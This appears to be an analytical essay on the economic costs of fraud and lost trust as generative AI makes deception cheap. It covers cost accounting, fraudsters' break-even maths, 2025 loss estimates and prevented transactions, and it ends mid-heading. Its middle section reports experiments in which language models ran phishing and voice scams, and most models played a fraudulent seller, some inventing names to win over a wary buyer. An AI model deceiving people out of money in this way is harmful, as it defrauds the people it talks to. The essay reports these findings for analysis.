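# The economic cost of lost trust when generative AI makes deception cheap

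## How fraud imposes costs on people who are never defrauded

Fraud costs more than what its victims lose, because it also changes how everyone else behaves. Shoppers avoid sellers they do not know, banks delay honest payments while staff look into them, and employers ask for proof of things they used to take on faith. Many of the people who bear these costs are never defrauded. Most public discussion of the cost of fraud covers only the victims' losses.

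Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, has made this old problem more pressing because it lets a fraudster write like a bank, speak like a particular colleague and forge a receipt at very low cost. The money that criminals take this way is hard to measure. It is even harder to measure what is lost when honest dealings never happen, or happen slowly and expensively, because people know that a voice or document could be fake. It is an open question whether these losses are a nuisance or seriously reduce the benefits of AI, and answering it first requires a clear accounting of the costs.

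### What generative AI changes

Forgery and impersonation are far older than computers. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara (2026) argues that the main change is their price. A convincing fake once required a video editor, a voice actor or a practised con artist, and now it requires a prompt or a ready-made service. Because each attempt costs almost nothing, a criminal can produce thousands of versions of a message and keep the ones that work. The criminal can also fit each version to its target by copying an institution's house style or the steps of a firm's approval procedure. Even conversation, traditionally the most laborious part of a con, no longer needs a human, because a chatbot can build rapport over a long period and then walk the victim through the payment.

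Ferrara describes a case from Hong Kong in early 2024 in which an employee joined what appeared to be a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues. Criminals had fabricated the meeting from publicly available video and voice recordings, and the employee authorised large transfers to several accounts. The firm's controls failed because, in practice, they depended on one person recognising familiar faces and voices.

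Until recently, a firm could sensibly rely on a familiar voice, because recognising one costs nothing and used to be good evidence. Trust saves money by making checks unnecessary. A buyer who trusts a seller needs no inspection, guarantee or lawyer. Without trust, they have to pay for substitutes, and when the substitutes cost more than the trade is worth, they don't trade. Much of the routine work of banks, courts and offices relies on signals, which are proofs that are informative only because they are costly to fake. When faking them becomes cheap, honest people can no longer use them either. Ferrara cites reports from 2025 of AI-generated receipts in expense claims, to which companies responded by replacing a quick human look with automated detection and cross-checks. An employee with a genuine receipt now has to go through the same checks as a colleague with a forged one. Ferrara calls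 all this added friction an "epistemic tax".

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

In 2011 a report commissioned by the UK Cabinet Office put the annual cost of cybercrime to Britain at £27 billion, about 1.8% of GDP. Experts and the press widely disbelieved it, and the Ministry of Defence asked a group of researchers to establish what was known. Their study, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012), separates four quantities.

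Criminal revenue is the gross receipts from a crime. For a gang that runs phishing sites (fake websites that trick people into entering their bank passwords), it is the money withdrawn from victims' accounts. Direct losses are that money plus everything else the victims suffer, including the hours spent restoring accounts, the purchases put off in the meantime, and distress. In practice, Anderson and colleagues mostly leave distress out because it is hard to measure.

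Indirect losses are what society forgoes because a kind of crime exists, whether or not any given attempt succeeds. When customers refuse to bank online after reading about phishing, their bank must keep branch staff and cheque-clearing facilities for them and cannot safely reach them by email, even though they have lost nothing to a phisher. Defence costs are the costs of prevention, from spam filters and fraud teams to the police. They include the inconvenience that defences cause honest people, for instance when a filter misclassifies an important message as spam.

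The cost to society is then a simple sum:

cost to society = direct losses + indirect losses + defence costs

The sum excludes criminal revenue because direct losses already include it. The cost multiplier is the combined indirect loss and defence cost for each dollar of direct loss.

Guarding against deception can cost far more than the deceivers earn. Anderson and colleagues report that the network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. If the rest of the world's spam was equally profitable, spammers earned about $8 million in total, less than a hundredth of what was spent on prevention. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap because filters also stop other threats, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

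Spam, however, is an extreme case. The reverse is true of tax and welfare fraud, where defences cost much less than the amounts stolen. Online payment card fraud lies in between. It took about 0.3% of e-commerce firms' turnover, and defences cost roughly as much as the fraud itself, but the business that consumers and merchants gave up out of fear was worth several times more. So a multiplier from one kind of fraud cannot be applied to another. Anderson and colleagues also refused to add up their figures, because some were fairly exact and others extremely rough, and they expected people to quote the total without the caveats. They were reasonably sure of little beyond the orders of magnitude.

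Official accounts have since become more detailed, though they still leave out indirect losses. The UK Home Office's *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026) estimates that fraud against individuals and businesses in England and Wales cost £14.4 billion in the year to March 2024. Of this, £5.0 billion went on precautions, £8.0 billion was harm to victims, and £1.4 billion went on the response by police, courts and banks. Fraud against individuals cost £9.2 billion, of which about a third (£3.2 billion) was money taken from them. Much of the rest was emotional harm, lost work and health care.

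The accounts for individuals leave out purchases that people never made because they feared fraud. They also assume that individuals spend nothing on protecting themselves, which Cornwell and Watkins concede is probably untrue. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) warns that fraud "erodes public trust" and makes restoring confidence one of its aims, but the £14.4 billion that it quotes for the damage excludes the value of honest trade that fear prevents.

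### An invented marketplace

A hypothetical online marketplace has 10 million sales a year, including fraudulent ones, at $100 each. Each buyer values a genuine item at $112, and its seller values it at $92. An honest sale leaves the buyer $12 better off and the seller $8 better off, for a combined gain, or surplus, of $20. In a fraudulent sale, the buyer pays $100 and receives nothing.

Suppose that generative AI raises the fraudulent share of sales from 1% to 3%. Both figures are inventions, chosen for easy arithmetic, and both are well above the 0.3% that Anderson and colleagues reported for card fraud. Before anyone reacts to the change, the marketplace looks like this:

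| | Without generative AI | With generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| All sales | 10 million | 10 million |
| Fraudulent sales | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Money taken from buyers | $10 million | $30 million |
| Honest sales | 9.9 million | 9.7 million |
| Surplus from honest sales | $198 million | $194 million |

The extra $20 million that criminals take is a transfer from buyers. However unjust that is, the money still exists. The $4 million fall in surplus is a net loss, which occurred because 200,000 fraudulent sales replaced honest ones. Honest sellers, whom no one defrauded, would have received $1.6 million of that surplus.

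A buyer who has read about fake listings may decide not to buy from an honest seller. In this forgone transaction, the buyer loses $12 of surplus, the seller loses $8, and no criminal gains anything. If fear prevented a million such transactions, and the buyers and sellers found nothing as good elsewhere, the marketplace would lose $20 million of surplus, as much as the whole increase in what criminals take. No victim would report this loss, and it would not appear in any bank's fraud statistics.

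These losses are an externality of fraud, meaning that they fall on people other than the criminals who cause them. A fraudster who posts fake listings does not compensate the honest seller whose customers have become wary. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) makes the same point about dishonest trade in general, counting among its costs both the money buyers are cheated out of and the legitimate business it drives out. Anderson and colleagues observe that a company may invest in protection only to the extent that it reduces the company's own direct costs, while a government can also consider indirect losses. Firms may well therefore spend too little on protection that mostly benefits others. They can also spend too much on defence. Anderson and colleagues thought it irrational for internet providers to pay hundreds of millions of dollars to cope with spam when the police could have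 arrested the spammers.

Good accounts report transfers and destroyed value separately because they are so different. David A. Anderson's *The Aggregate Cost of Crime in the United States* (2021) does this for all crime. The annual cost comes to between $4.71 and $5.76 trillion with transfers from victims to criminals, and between $2.86 and $3.92 trillion without them, a difference of more than $1.8 trillion.

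Productivity gains from AI are newly created value, so they should be compared with the value that fraud destroys. Adding the $20 million transfer to the destroyed surplus would count money that changed hands as value destroyed. One might object that a thief's gain should not count as a benefit to society, and that leaving transfers out makes theft look harmless. The objection is fair when the question is how badly fraud hurts people, and the Home Office figure does include the money taken from victims. Listing the transfer and the destroyed surplus on separate lines lets readers use whichever convention suits their question.

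When a bank reimburses a victim, the loss moves to the bank. Cornwell and Watkins leave reimbursements out of their total because including both the victim's loss and the bank's payment would count the same money twice.

### Compared with what

The left-hand column of the table shows what the same marketplace would look like in the same year without generative AI, so only the difference between the columns is a cost of AI. Of the 300,000 fraudulent sales, 100,000 would have happened anyway, so AI accounts for two-thirds of the total. Some buyers would also have stayed away without AI, when 1% of sales were fraudulent, so AI did not cause their caution.

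Governments compare options in much the same way. Under the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), officials measure every proposal against "business as usual", the outcome they would expect if the proposal did not go ahead. Generative AI is harder to appraise this way because it has already arrived. Analysts cannot observe the marketplace without it, so they have to reconstruct that marketplace from evidence.

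Earlier fraud figures are a poor substitute. The follow-up to the 2012 study, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value in seven years, before today's generative tools existed. As a proportion of all payments, it had fallen slightly, because payments had grown even faster. An analyst who compared only the two totals could have attributed the rise to whatever technology was new at the time, when it came mostly from growth in payments.

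The counterfactual also removes generative AI's benefits to the marketplace, such as clearer listings or better fraud detection. Analysts should count these benefits separately rather than subtract them from the cost estimate without saying so.

### Erosion or containment

Researchers disagree about how large the indirect costs of AI-enabled fraud will become. Ferrara, who is among the more worried, argues that as synthetic media spreads and becomes harder to recognise, societies "may rationally discount digital evidence altogether". If convincing fakes are common and checking is expensive, disbelief is a reasonable policy for each person, even though it harms everyone who tells the truth. It also helps the guilty, who can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. If people came to distrust ordinary messages, documents and calls this much, the damage would reach nearly every transaction conducted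 at a distance and could offset much of what AI adds to the economy.

That last step is a possibility, and Ferrara does not estimate its size. The paper is a conceptual argument supported by cases, which Ferrara chose to illustrate different mechanisms, not to show how common each one is. Ferrara does not treat the outcome as inevitable, and recommends that institutions rely on procedures they can audit, such as confirming a large transfer through a separate channel, instead of trusting what looks authentic.

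Others expect defences and institutions to contain the problem, as they have contained earlier kinds of fraud. Their best evidence is the payment figures, which show that fraud did not grow as a share of payments over seven years in which phones replaced computers as the usual consumer device and many services moved to the cloud. Anderson and colleagues had already pointed out that the internet brought substantial productivity gains, and that society could be much better off overall even if the costs of crime rose.

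I find neither case sufficient, would be one reaction; a better one is to ask what the payment record can prove.

The payment record covers fraud that a bank can check for by comparing each transaction with its own data. Generative AI is most useful against checks in which a person judges whether a face, voice or document seems genuine. Containment therefore depends on how cheaply institutions can replace those checks with ones that do not rely on appearances. A second approver or a call back to a known number may well stop the fraud, but it also adds time to every honest payment, so the fraud rate alone cannot settle the disagreement. If fraud in the invented marketplace fell back to 1% of sales, the cause might be a cheap and effective defence, or it might equally be that wary buyers now bought only from the best-known sellers. Direct losses would look the same in both cases, but the lost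 surplus would be far larger in the second.

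## Estimating how much fraud there is and how much AI adds

The more fraud people expect, the more they avoid strangers and check up on them. Estimating these indirect costs therefore requires estimating how much fraud there is and what share is AI-attributable, meaning it would not exist without generative AI. Published totals of what Americans lost to fraud in 2025 range from about $16 billion to $148 billion, and nobody has directly measured how much of that AI caused. A fraudster's costs and revenue are a good place to start, because they suggest what kind of fraud cheap AI should add, and therefore where official statistics are likely to miss it.

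### When an attempt pays

A fraudster who wants to make money will approach a target only if

chance of success × sum taken > cost of the attempt

A fraud attempt breaks even when its chance of success equals its cost divided by the sum it would bring in. Suppose each attempt to talk someone into paying $70 takes an hour of work, and the hour costs $5. The fraudster then has to succeed at least once in every 14 attempts to avoid a loss. If software can hold the same conversation for 5 cents, one success in 1,400 is enough.

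The table below applies the condition to different kinds of target, using made-up figures.

| Target | Chance of success | Sum taken | Average takings | Profit if an attempt costs $5 | Profit if an attempt costs 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, with savings | 2% | $2,000 | $40.00 | $35.00 | $39.95 |
| Trusting, poor | 2% | $150 | $3.00 | −$2.00 | $2.95 |
| Sceptical, with savings | 0.1% | $2,000 | $2.00 | −$3.00 | $1.95 |
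| Sceptical, poor | 0.1% | $150 | $0.15 | −$4.85 | $0.10 |

Trusting people with savings were already worth approaching, so AI makes little difference to them. When an attempt cost $5, fraudsters would have lost money by approaching anyone else. At 5 cents, everyone is worth approaching. Attempts on poor and sceptical people would make an average profit of 10 cents each, so a million attempts would make $100,000, with a thousand victims losing $150 each. The other 999,000 people would lose no money, but each would have one more reason to distrust the next message.

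Automating conversation also changes which stories fraudsters tell. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), the computer scientist Cormac Herley asked why people who send emails about stranded fortunes use such a notorious and unlikely tale. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that takes time and may come to nothing. A ridiculous story saves labour by putting off people who would later have doubts. A fraudster with a chatbot has much less labour to save, and can tell a believable story and correspond at length with doubters.

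Besides conversation, a fraudster needs accounts that a platform does not shut down, and some way to receive the money and hide where it went. Suppose these cost another $1 per attempt. Automation that makes the conversation a hundred times cheaper then cuts the total cost from $6 to $1.05, a little under sixfold. If each success brings in $70, the fraudster needs one success in about 67 attempts to break even, rather than the one in 1,400 that would be enough if conversation were the only cost. Estimates based only on the price of AI will therefore exaggerate how much fraud it makes profitable.

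### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested parts of this calculation by using AI to do a fraudster's work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 people who had signed up for a study. Of those who received a generic phishing email, 12% clicked its link. The rate was 54% for spear phishing emails, which are tailored to the recipient, whether human experts wrote them or an AI system did the research and writing by itself. When a person corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%. The AI matched the experts without an expert having to study each recipient, though a click does not necessarily lead to a payment.

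In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) built voice agents on an OpenAI model and had them carry out common phone scams from start to finish. The agents succeeded in between 20% and 60% of attempts, depending on the scam, at an average cost of about 75 cents per success. The researchers played the victims and went along with the caller, so the success rates measure whether the software could complete the steps, not whether a real person would have believed it.

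*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), a more recent experiment, reports the price of an entire sales conversation. Ten widely available models played the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which an item is free, the buyer pays for delivery in advance, and nothing arrives. The instructions described the seller's task plainly, without calling it a scam or using any trick to get round the models' safety training. The same model played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from credulous to guarded. Each model had 30 conversations with each character, 1,200 in all. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, classified the conversations by what happened to the buyer's money and checked the labels against those of two human coders.

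Buyers paid in advance in 737 conversations, or 61%. Grok, from xAI, refused every time, and Meta's Muse stopped to warn the buyer in almost half of its conversations, while the other eight models played the seller in nearly all of theirs. Some models protected the buyer without refusing. Claude Opus, from Anthropic, played the seller 113 times, and in 88 of those it agreed that the buyer didn't have to pay until the item arrived. In 133 conversations, the seller noticed that the arrangement might be a scam and took the money anyway.

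Three of the four buyers paid in about 90% of the conversations in which the seller cooperated. The fourth, a guarded buyer who wanted evidence of a real, traceable person, paid in 21%. Several models convinced this buyer by making up a name or telephone number, which a human swindler could have done just as easily.

The low cost is new. All 1,200 conversations cost about $18, including the buyer's side, which a real fraudster would not have to pay for. That is 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. Each payment was a delivery fee of $70, or $35 if the buyer insisted on paying half up front.

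The 61% payment rate doesn't predict how real people would behave. Squire wrote the buyers to want the item and to be open to persuasion, and told them that they were in a simulation. One model also played both parts, so the results can't show whether the seller was skilled or the buyer gullible. The cost figure is more reliable. If real people paid at a hundredth of the simulated rate, and only $35 each, a conversation would still bring in about 21 cents on average, roughly 14 times what it cost in model fees. The experiment left out the costs of listings, accounts and moving the money, which would probably determine whether the scam was profitable.

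AI may make fraud more likely to succeed as well as cheaper. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Running a con is different from asking for a donation because it has to overcome the target's suspicion. But people in this study gave away real money, unlike participants in the fraud experiments. If a fraudster's success rate tripled, the smallest sum worth trying to steal would fall by two-thirds.

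Attacks so far fit the idea that AI mostly makes old methods cheaper. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the agency considered these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Its warning was about hacking, and scams may develop differently. If they follow the same pattern, AI will mostly increase the number of familiar frauds, and its effect will be hard to identify in loss statistics.

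### Why the totals for 2025 differ so much

Most fraud statistics are based on complaints. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, keeps its own count and put reported losses at about $16 billion (FTC, 2026).

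Other organisations have tried to include victims who never complained. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) gives a survey-based estimate of $68 billion. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) scales up the FBI's total to $148 billion. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an international non-profit, estimates $442 billion for 42 countries, also from a survey. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, presented that figure as the cost to the whole world.

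| Source | Losses in 2025 | Whose losses | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | About $16 billion | Consumers | Adds up reports of fraud |
| FBI | $20.9 billion | Individuals and businesses | Adds up complaints about all internet crime |
| Gallup | $68 billion | US adults | Survey, scaled up to the population |
| Consumer Federation of America | $148.2 billion | As for the FBI | FBI total multiplied by 7.1 |
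| Global Anti-Scam Alliance | $442 billion | People in 42 countries | Surveys |

Some of the gaps come from different definitions. The FBI includes ransomware and data breaches, and fraud accounts for $17.7 billion of its total. About $3 billion is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to divert payments, mostly from companies. The FTC covers only consumers. According to the Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the agency pools reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's could count the same loss twice. Gallup counted only cases in which someone deceived the victim, which leaves out most stolen card details and identity theft. It also asked how much people originally lost, including any money they later recovered.

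#### How Gallup reached $68 billion

Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults by web and post in January and February 2026. They belonged to a standing panel that it recruits mainly by dialling random telephone numbers, and it weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, race and education. People said whether anyone had deceived them or a member of their household out of money during 2025, and then described the most costly case. In all, 472 people reported one. To avoid counting households twice, Gallup based its national total only on respondents who had been the victims themselves:

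5.8% of adults × 267 million adults × $4,371 average loss ≈ $68 billion

The average loss is the weak point in the estimate. Across all the scams that people described, including those that hit another member of the household, the mean loss was $5,578 but the median was $500. Ash (2026) notes in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* that 56% of the scams cost $500 or less. Few people therefore account for most of the money. If Gallup had multiplied the number of victims by the median, it would have missed the large losses and underestimated the national total at less than $8 billion.

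About 300 respondents had been victims themselves. A single victim who lost $60,000 would have raised the average loss per victim by $200 and the national estimate by about $3 billion. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which victims happened to be surveyed, and Gallup gives a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion.

Surveys of this size can also miss the largest losses. The FBI received complaints from 18,589 people who had each lost more than $100,000 in cases involving cryptocurrency. That is about one American adult in 14,000, so a sample of 5,173 would probably include none of them. Complaint data capture such losses far better. For that reason, the $68 billion estimate may be too low. It also leaves out second scams on the same household and losses that people had forgotten or preferred not to mention.

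#### How many losses go unreported

In Gallup's survey, victims reported 79% of cases to at least one organisation, usually a bank, but only 13% to the FTC or federal law enforcement. They were more likely to tell federal authorities about larger scams, reporting about 3% of those under $125, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more.

If AI makes fraud cheap enough to be worth attempting for small sums and against sceptical targets, much of the additional fraud will cause small losses, which federal complaint data almost entirely miss. A million more frauds at $100 each would add $100 million to victims' losses but, at a 3% reporting rate, only $3 million to reported losses.

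The pattern is also a problem for the Consumer Federation of America's $148 billion estimate. Its multiplier of 7.1 comes from a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of fraud victims had reported to law enforcement. Applying it to money assumes that victims also reported 14% of the dollars lost, but large losses are more likely to be reported and make up most of the money. If victims reported 20% of losses by value, the multiplier would be 5 and the total about $104 billion. Other errors make the estimate too low. The 14% includes victims who reported only to local police, and the FBI's figures would miss them. The Consumer Federation of America considers 7.1 conservative and mentions studies that imply 20 to 25. The survey also covered individuals, so it can't be used to estimate how often companies report.

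The FTC has faced the same difficulty in estimating older people's losses. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $2.4 billion in 2024. According to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*, the agency estimated their actual losses at $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method. Losses above $100,000 made up about 68% of the reported dollars, so an assumption about how often people report such losses can change the estimate by tens of billions.

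Gallup's figure is the most useful of the five for estimating the effects of AI on individuals. It includes people who never complained, it comes from a representative sample, and its calculation can be checked. Its range is wide, but the Consumer Federation of America's single number is at least as uncertain and is given without a range.

### What it means for a scam to involve AI

In 2025 the FBI began to mark complaints that referred to artificial intelligence. There were 22,364, about 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. The proportion varied widely between types of crime.

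| Type of crime | Reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
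| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

AI came up in complaints covering only 1% of losses from business email compromise, the category that includes frauds like the fake video meeting in Hong Kong. Investment fraud makes up about 70% of all AI-related losses.

The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". This test is loose, because a complaint about a bogus fund that promised AI-driven trading would meet it even if the fraudsters used no AI. It also depends on the victim thinking to mention AI. Gallup asked every victim directly whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake (a fabricated recording or image of a person), and 12% said yes, more than five times the proportion of FBI complaints marked as AI-related. The two groups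 of victims differ, but asking directly probably explains much of the gap.

Asking victims directly whether AI was used also has limits. Gallup let respondents judge this for themselves and warns that they may find AI hard to detect. A victim might notice a robotic voice or an odd-looking video, but can't easily tell that AI wrote or translated a message, drafted a website or picked the targets. Other victims may wrongly blame AI, perhaps because being fooled by a convincing fake is less embarrassing than falling for a simple lie.

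The FBI reports that investment fraud cost victims more than $8 billion, while complaints mentioning AI accounted for $632 million, and concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". This may well be true, but the comparison does not show it, because fraudsters may not have used AI in most of the remaining cases.

Even perfect detection would show only which frauds involved AI, not which ones AI caused. A gang that switches from human writers to a chatbot uses AI in every subsequent fraud, including those it would have committed anyway. This distinction is especially important for investment fraud, which accounts for most of the AI-related losses. The FBI attributes most of the $7.2 billion that Americans lost to cryptocurrency investment scams to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. These groups already had cheap labour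 and a method that worked. AI may help them hold more conversations, but many of their victims would have lost money without it.

The history of reported losses also does not show how much AI adds to fraud. In the FBI's figures, losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022. After ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, they grew by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Percentage growth was slower after the release, but the dollar increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest of the five years. These figures alone are not enough to tell whether growth would have slowed further without AI or been the same.

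### A range for the AI-attributable share

A rough range comes from applying both measures of AI involvement to Gallup's total:

4.3% of $68 billion ≈ $3 billion

12% of $68 billion ≈ $8 billion

The Consumer Federation of America's figure falls within this range for a different reason. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* multiplies the FBI's $893 million by 7.1 to get $6.3 billion. That amount is part of the $148 billion national total, not an addition to it as the press release describes, because the FBI applies its AI label to complaints it has already counted.

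Treating $3 billion to $8 billion as the amount that AI caused requires a strong assumption. Leaving aside victims who blame AI by mistake, the relationship is:

AI-attributable share = share that victims link to AI ÷ proportion of AI involvement that they notice × proportion of AI-involved losses that would not have happened otherwise

If victims notice half of the AI involvement, and half of the AI-involved losses would not have happened without AI, the two corrections cancel and the simple calculation gives the right answer. They may not cancel in practice, so the next table shows how much the result changes with different guesses for the two unknown proportions.

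| Share that victims link to AI | Proportion noticed | Proportion caused by AI | AI-attributable share | Share of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | All | A quarter | 1.1% | $0.7 billion |
| 4.3% | Half | Half | 4.3% | $2.9 billion |
| 12% | Half | Half | 12% | $8.2 billion |
| 12% | A quarter | Half | 24% | $16.3 billion |

The FBI's series gives an upper limit on AI's share of fraud losses. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025. If AI had caused the whole increase, it would account for about 51% of 2025 losses. The same share of Gallup's total would be about $34 billion. The true share is very probably well below that, because losses were already growing quickly before the tools existed. It could be higher only if fraud would have fallen without AI.

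Sampling error widens the range further. The simple calculation gives $1.4 billion to almost $14 billion when the ends of Gallup's confidence interval replace the $68 billion. That range leaves out the uncertainty in the 12%, which has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way because it represents fewer than 60 of the scams that people described.

The 12% is also a proportion of scams, but the calculation applies it to money. That works if scams involving AI cost victims the same on average as other scams. In the FBI's data, the average loss in complaints that mention AI is about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. If the same were true of Gallup's victims, the 12% of scams involving AI would account for about 23% of the money lost, or close to $16 billion. If AI instead adds mostly small frauds, as the break-even condition suggests, its share of the money would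 be smaller than its share of the cases. AI could also do both, helping some gangs take very large sums and others take $35 at a time.

The range excludes several kinds of loss. Gallup's survey covers adults as private individuals, so it omits fake invoices, impersonated executives, and forged documents that deceive a bank but not a customer. It also counts only money, although 73% of people in affected households told Gallup that the scam had harmed their mental health or wellbeing. Losses in other countries are also excluded.

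A reasonable working range for AI-related fraud losses among individual victims in the United States in 2025 is $3 billion to $8 billion, though less than $1 billion and more than $15 billion are both possible. An estimate for 2026 should probably assume that AI accounts for a higher share of losses, because models have become cheaper and more capable since 2025 and the National Cyber Security Centre dates a rise in AI-assisted attacks to September 2026.

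## Estimating the transactions that fear of fraud prevents

Transactions that people avoid leave no record, so researchers have had to infer them from surveys, merchants' accounts and movements of money. A count of these transactions does not by itself measure the economic loss, because someone who decides against a purchase still has the money and often buys the same thing somewhere that feels safer.

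An analyst therefore has to estimate how many honest transactions fear prevents, find out what people do instead, and count only the surplus they lose:

loss = (transactions that move elsewhere × surplus lost by moving) + (transactions that vanish × their full surplus)

### Missing revenue and lost surplus

Suppose that news of AI-generated listings stops 5% of the 10 million sales in the invented marketplace, compared with the same marketplace without generative AI. For simplicity, suppose also that all 500,000 missing purchases would have been from honest sellers. In 300,000 cases, the buyer goes to a shop or a better-known website instead, and pays more, travels further or settles for something less suitable. Buyer and seller together gain $15 from each of these sales instead of $20. In the other 200,000 cases, the person buys nothing.

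| What buyers do instead | Purchases | Surplus lost on each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy elsewhere | 300,000 | $5 | $1.5 million |
| Buy nothing | 200,000 | $20 | $4.0 million |
| All | 500,000 | | $5.5 million |

The marketplace is missing $50 million of revenue, but the loss to society is $5.5 million, or 11 cents for each missing dollar. The loss would be $2.5 million if all the missing buyers bought elsewhere and $10 million if they all gave up on the purchase. Even with an exact count of the missing sales, estimates of the loss could differ fourfold, so an analyst also needs to know how many buyers went elsewhere and how many gave up.

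Asking the sellers would not give an accurate estimate of the economic loss. They made $8 on each sale, so they would report $4 million in lost profit. That figure includes profit that rival sellers now earn on the 300,000 purchases that moved to them, and it leaves out all of the buyers' losses.

Fraudulent sales had already displaced $4 million of surplus in this marketplace. If the amount of fraud stays the same, the buyers' caution brings the total value destroyed to $9.5 million.

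### Two British calculations

Anderson and colleagues made this kind of estimate for the United Kingdom in 2010. In a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 14% of British consumers said that security concerns had kept them from buying online. The researchers counted these consumers as 8.7 million lost customers. The country spent £27 billion a year in online shops. If each lost customer had spent as much online as the average for everyone else, the shops would have taken about £4.4 billion more, or $6.9 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

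The researchers put the actual loss at "perhaps $700m", about a tenth of that, because most of the missing online sales took place in ordinary shops instead. They considered the easier search, lower distribution costs and lower prices from stronger competition that these shoppers had given up, but counted only the easier search as a net gain to the economy. Leaving out the lower prices is sound, because a price cut that comes from competition moves money from seller to buyer. It is harder to defend leaving out distribution, because if a warehouse uses less labour and space than a high-street shop, the economy loses a real saving when a frightened customer goes to the shop.

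Anderson and colleagues do not show how they derived $700 million from these considerations, so the figure is best read as an informed judgement. The estimate works out to about $80 a year for each person who stayed away.

Their calculation for online banking is easier to follow. The Eurostat survey suggested that security concerns kept 16% of people from banking online, and an unofficial estimate put the saving in support costs at $70 a year for each new online customer:

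about 10 million people × $70 ≈ $700 million

This estimate measures roughly the right cost, since the $70 represents staff time and other resources that banks could have used elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues call the result highly uncertain. It may be too high, because some of the 16% might have avoided online banking even if they had thought it safe. It may also be too low, because the $70 is calculated as if the bank would keep its branches open anyway. If nearly everyone banked online, a bank could close branches and save far more. The $70 also omits the time customers spend travelling to a branch and queuing.

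Both estimates apply the survey percentage to the whole British population, including children. Counting only adults would reduce each estimate by about a fifth, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Neither result can simply be scaled up to the present. Online shops made 9.5% of British retail sales in 2010 and make a much larger share today. How much people lose by staying offline also depends on which offline services remain. Someone whose nearest bank branch has closed loses more by avoiding online banking than someone who can walk to a branch.

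### Honest orders that merchants refuse

Merchants also prevent honest transactions when they turn away orders that look suspicious. In a survey by Cybersource, a card-processing company owned by Visa, online merchants said they rejected 4.3% of orders for fear of fraud. Some of those orders were fraudulent. Cybersource also sold fraud prevention, so it had a reason to make the problem look large. Anderson and colleagues assumed that a capable firm might refuse valid orders worth 2% of its online turnover. That came to £1 billion ($1.6 billion) on about £50 billion of British online shopping.

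The estimate for refused orders, unlike the one for consumers, includes their full value, even though a refused customer can try another card or another shop. If the lost surplus was between 5% and 20% of the price, as in the invented marketplace, the refusals cost between $80 million and $320 million, and consumers' own caution cost more. Even with this correction, fear of card fraud would have cost more than the fraud itself. Online card fraud cost Britain about $210 million directly, and the two indirect losses together would still be roughly four or five times that.

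Merchants have good commercial reasons to refuse honest customers. Suppose a seller makes $8 on an honest order and loses an item worth $92 if the buyer pays with a stolen card. The seller does better to refuse any order with more than an 8% chance of being fraudulent. If 100 orders each carry a 10% risk, refusing them all avoids an expected loss of $920 on ten fraudulent orders and gives up $720 of profit on 90 honest ones, leaving the seller $200 better off. If each honest buyer would have gained $12 from the purchase, those buyers lose $1,080 in total, but that loss doesn't appear in the seller's accounts. If generative AI helps thieves pass for ordinary customers, more honest orders will look risky enough to refuse.

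### Genuine calls and messages that go unanswered

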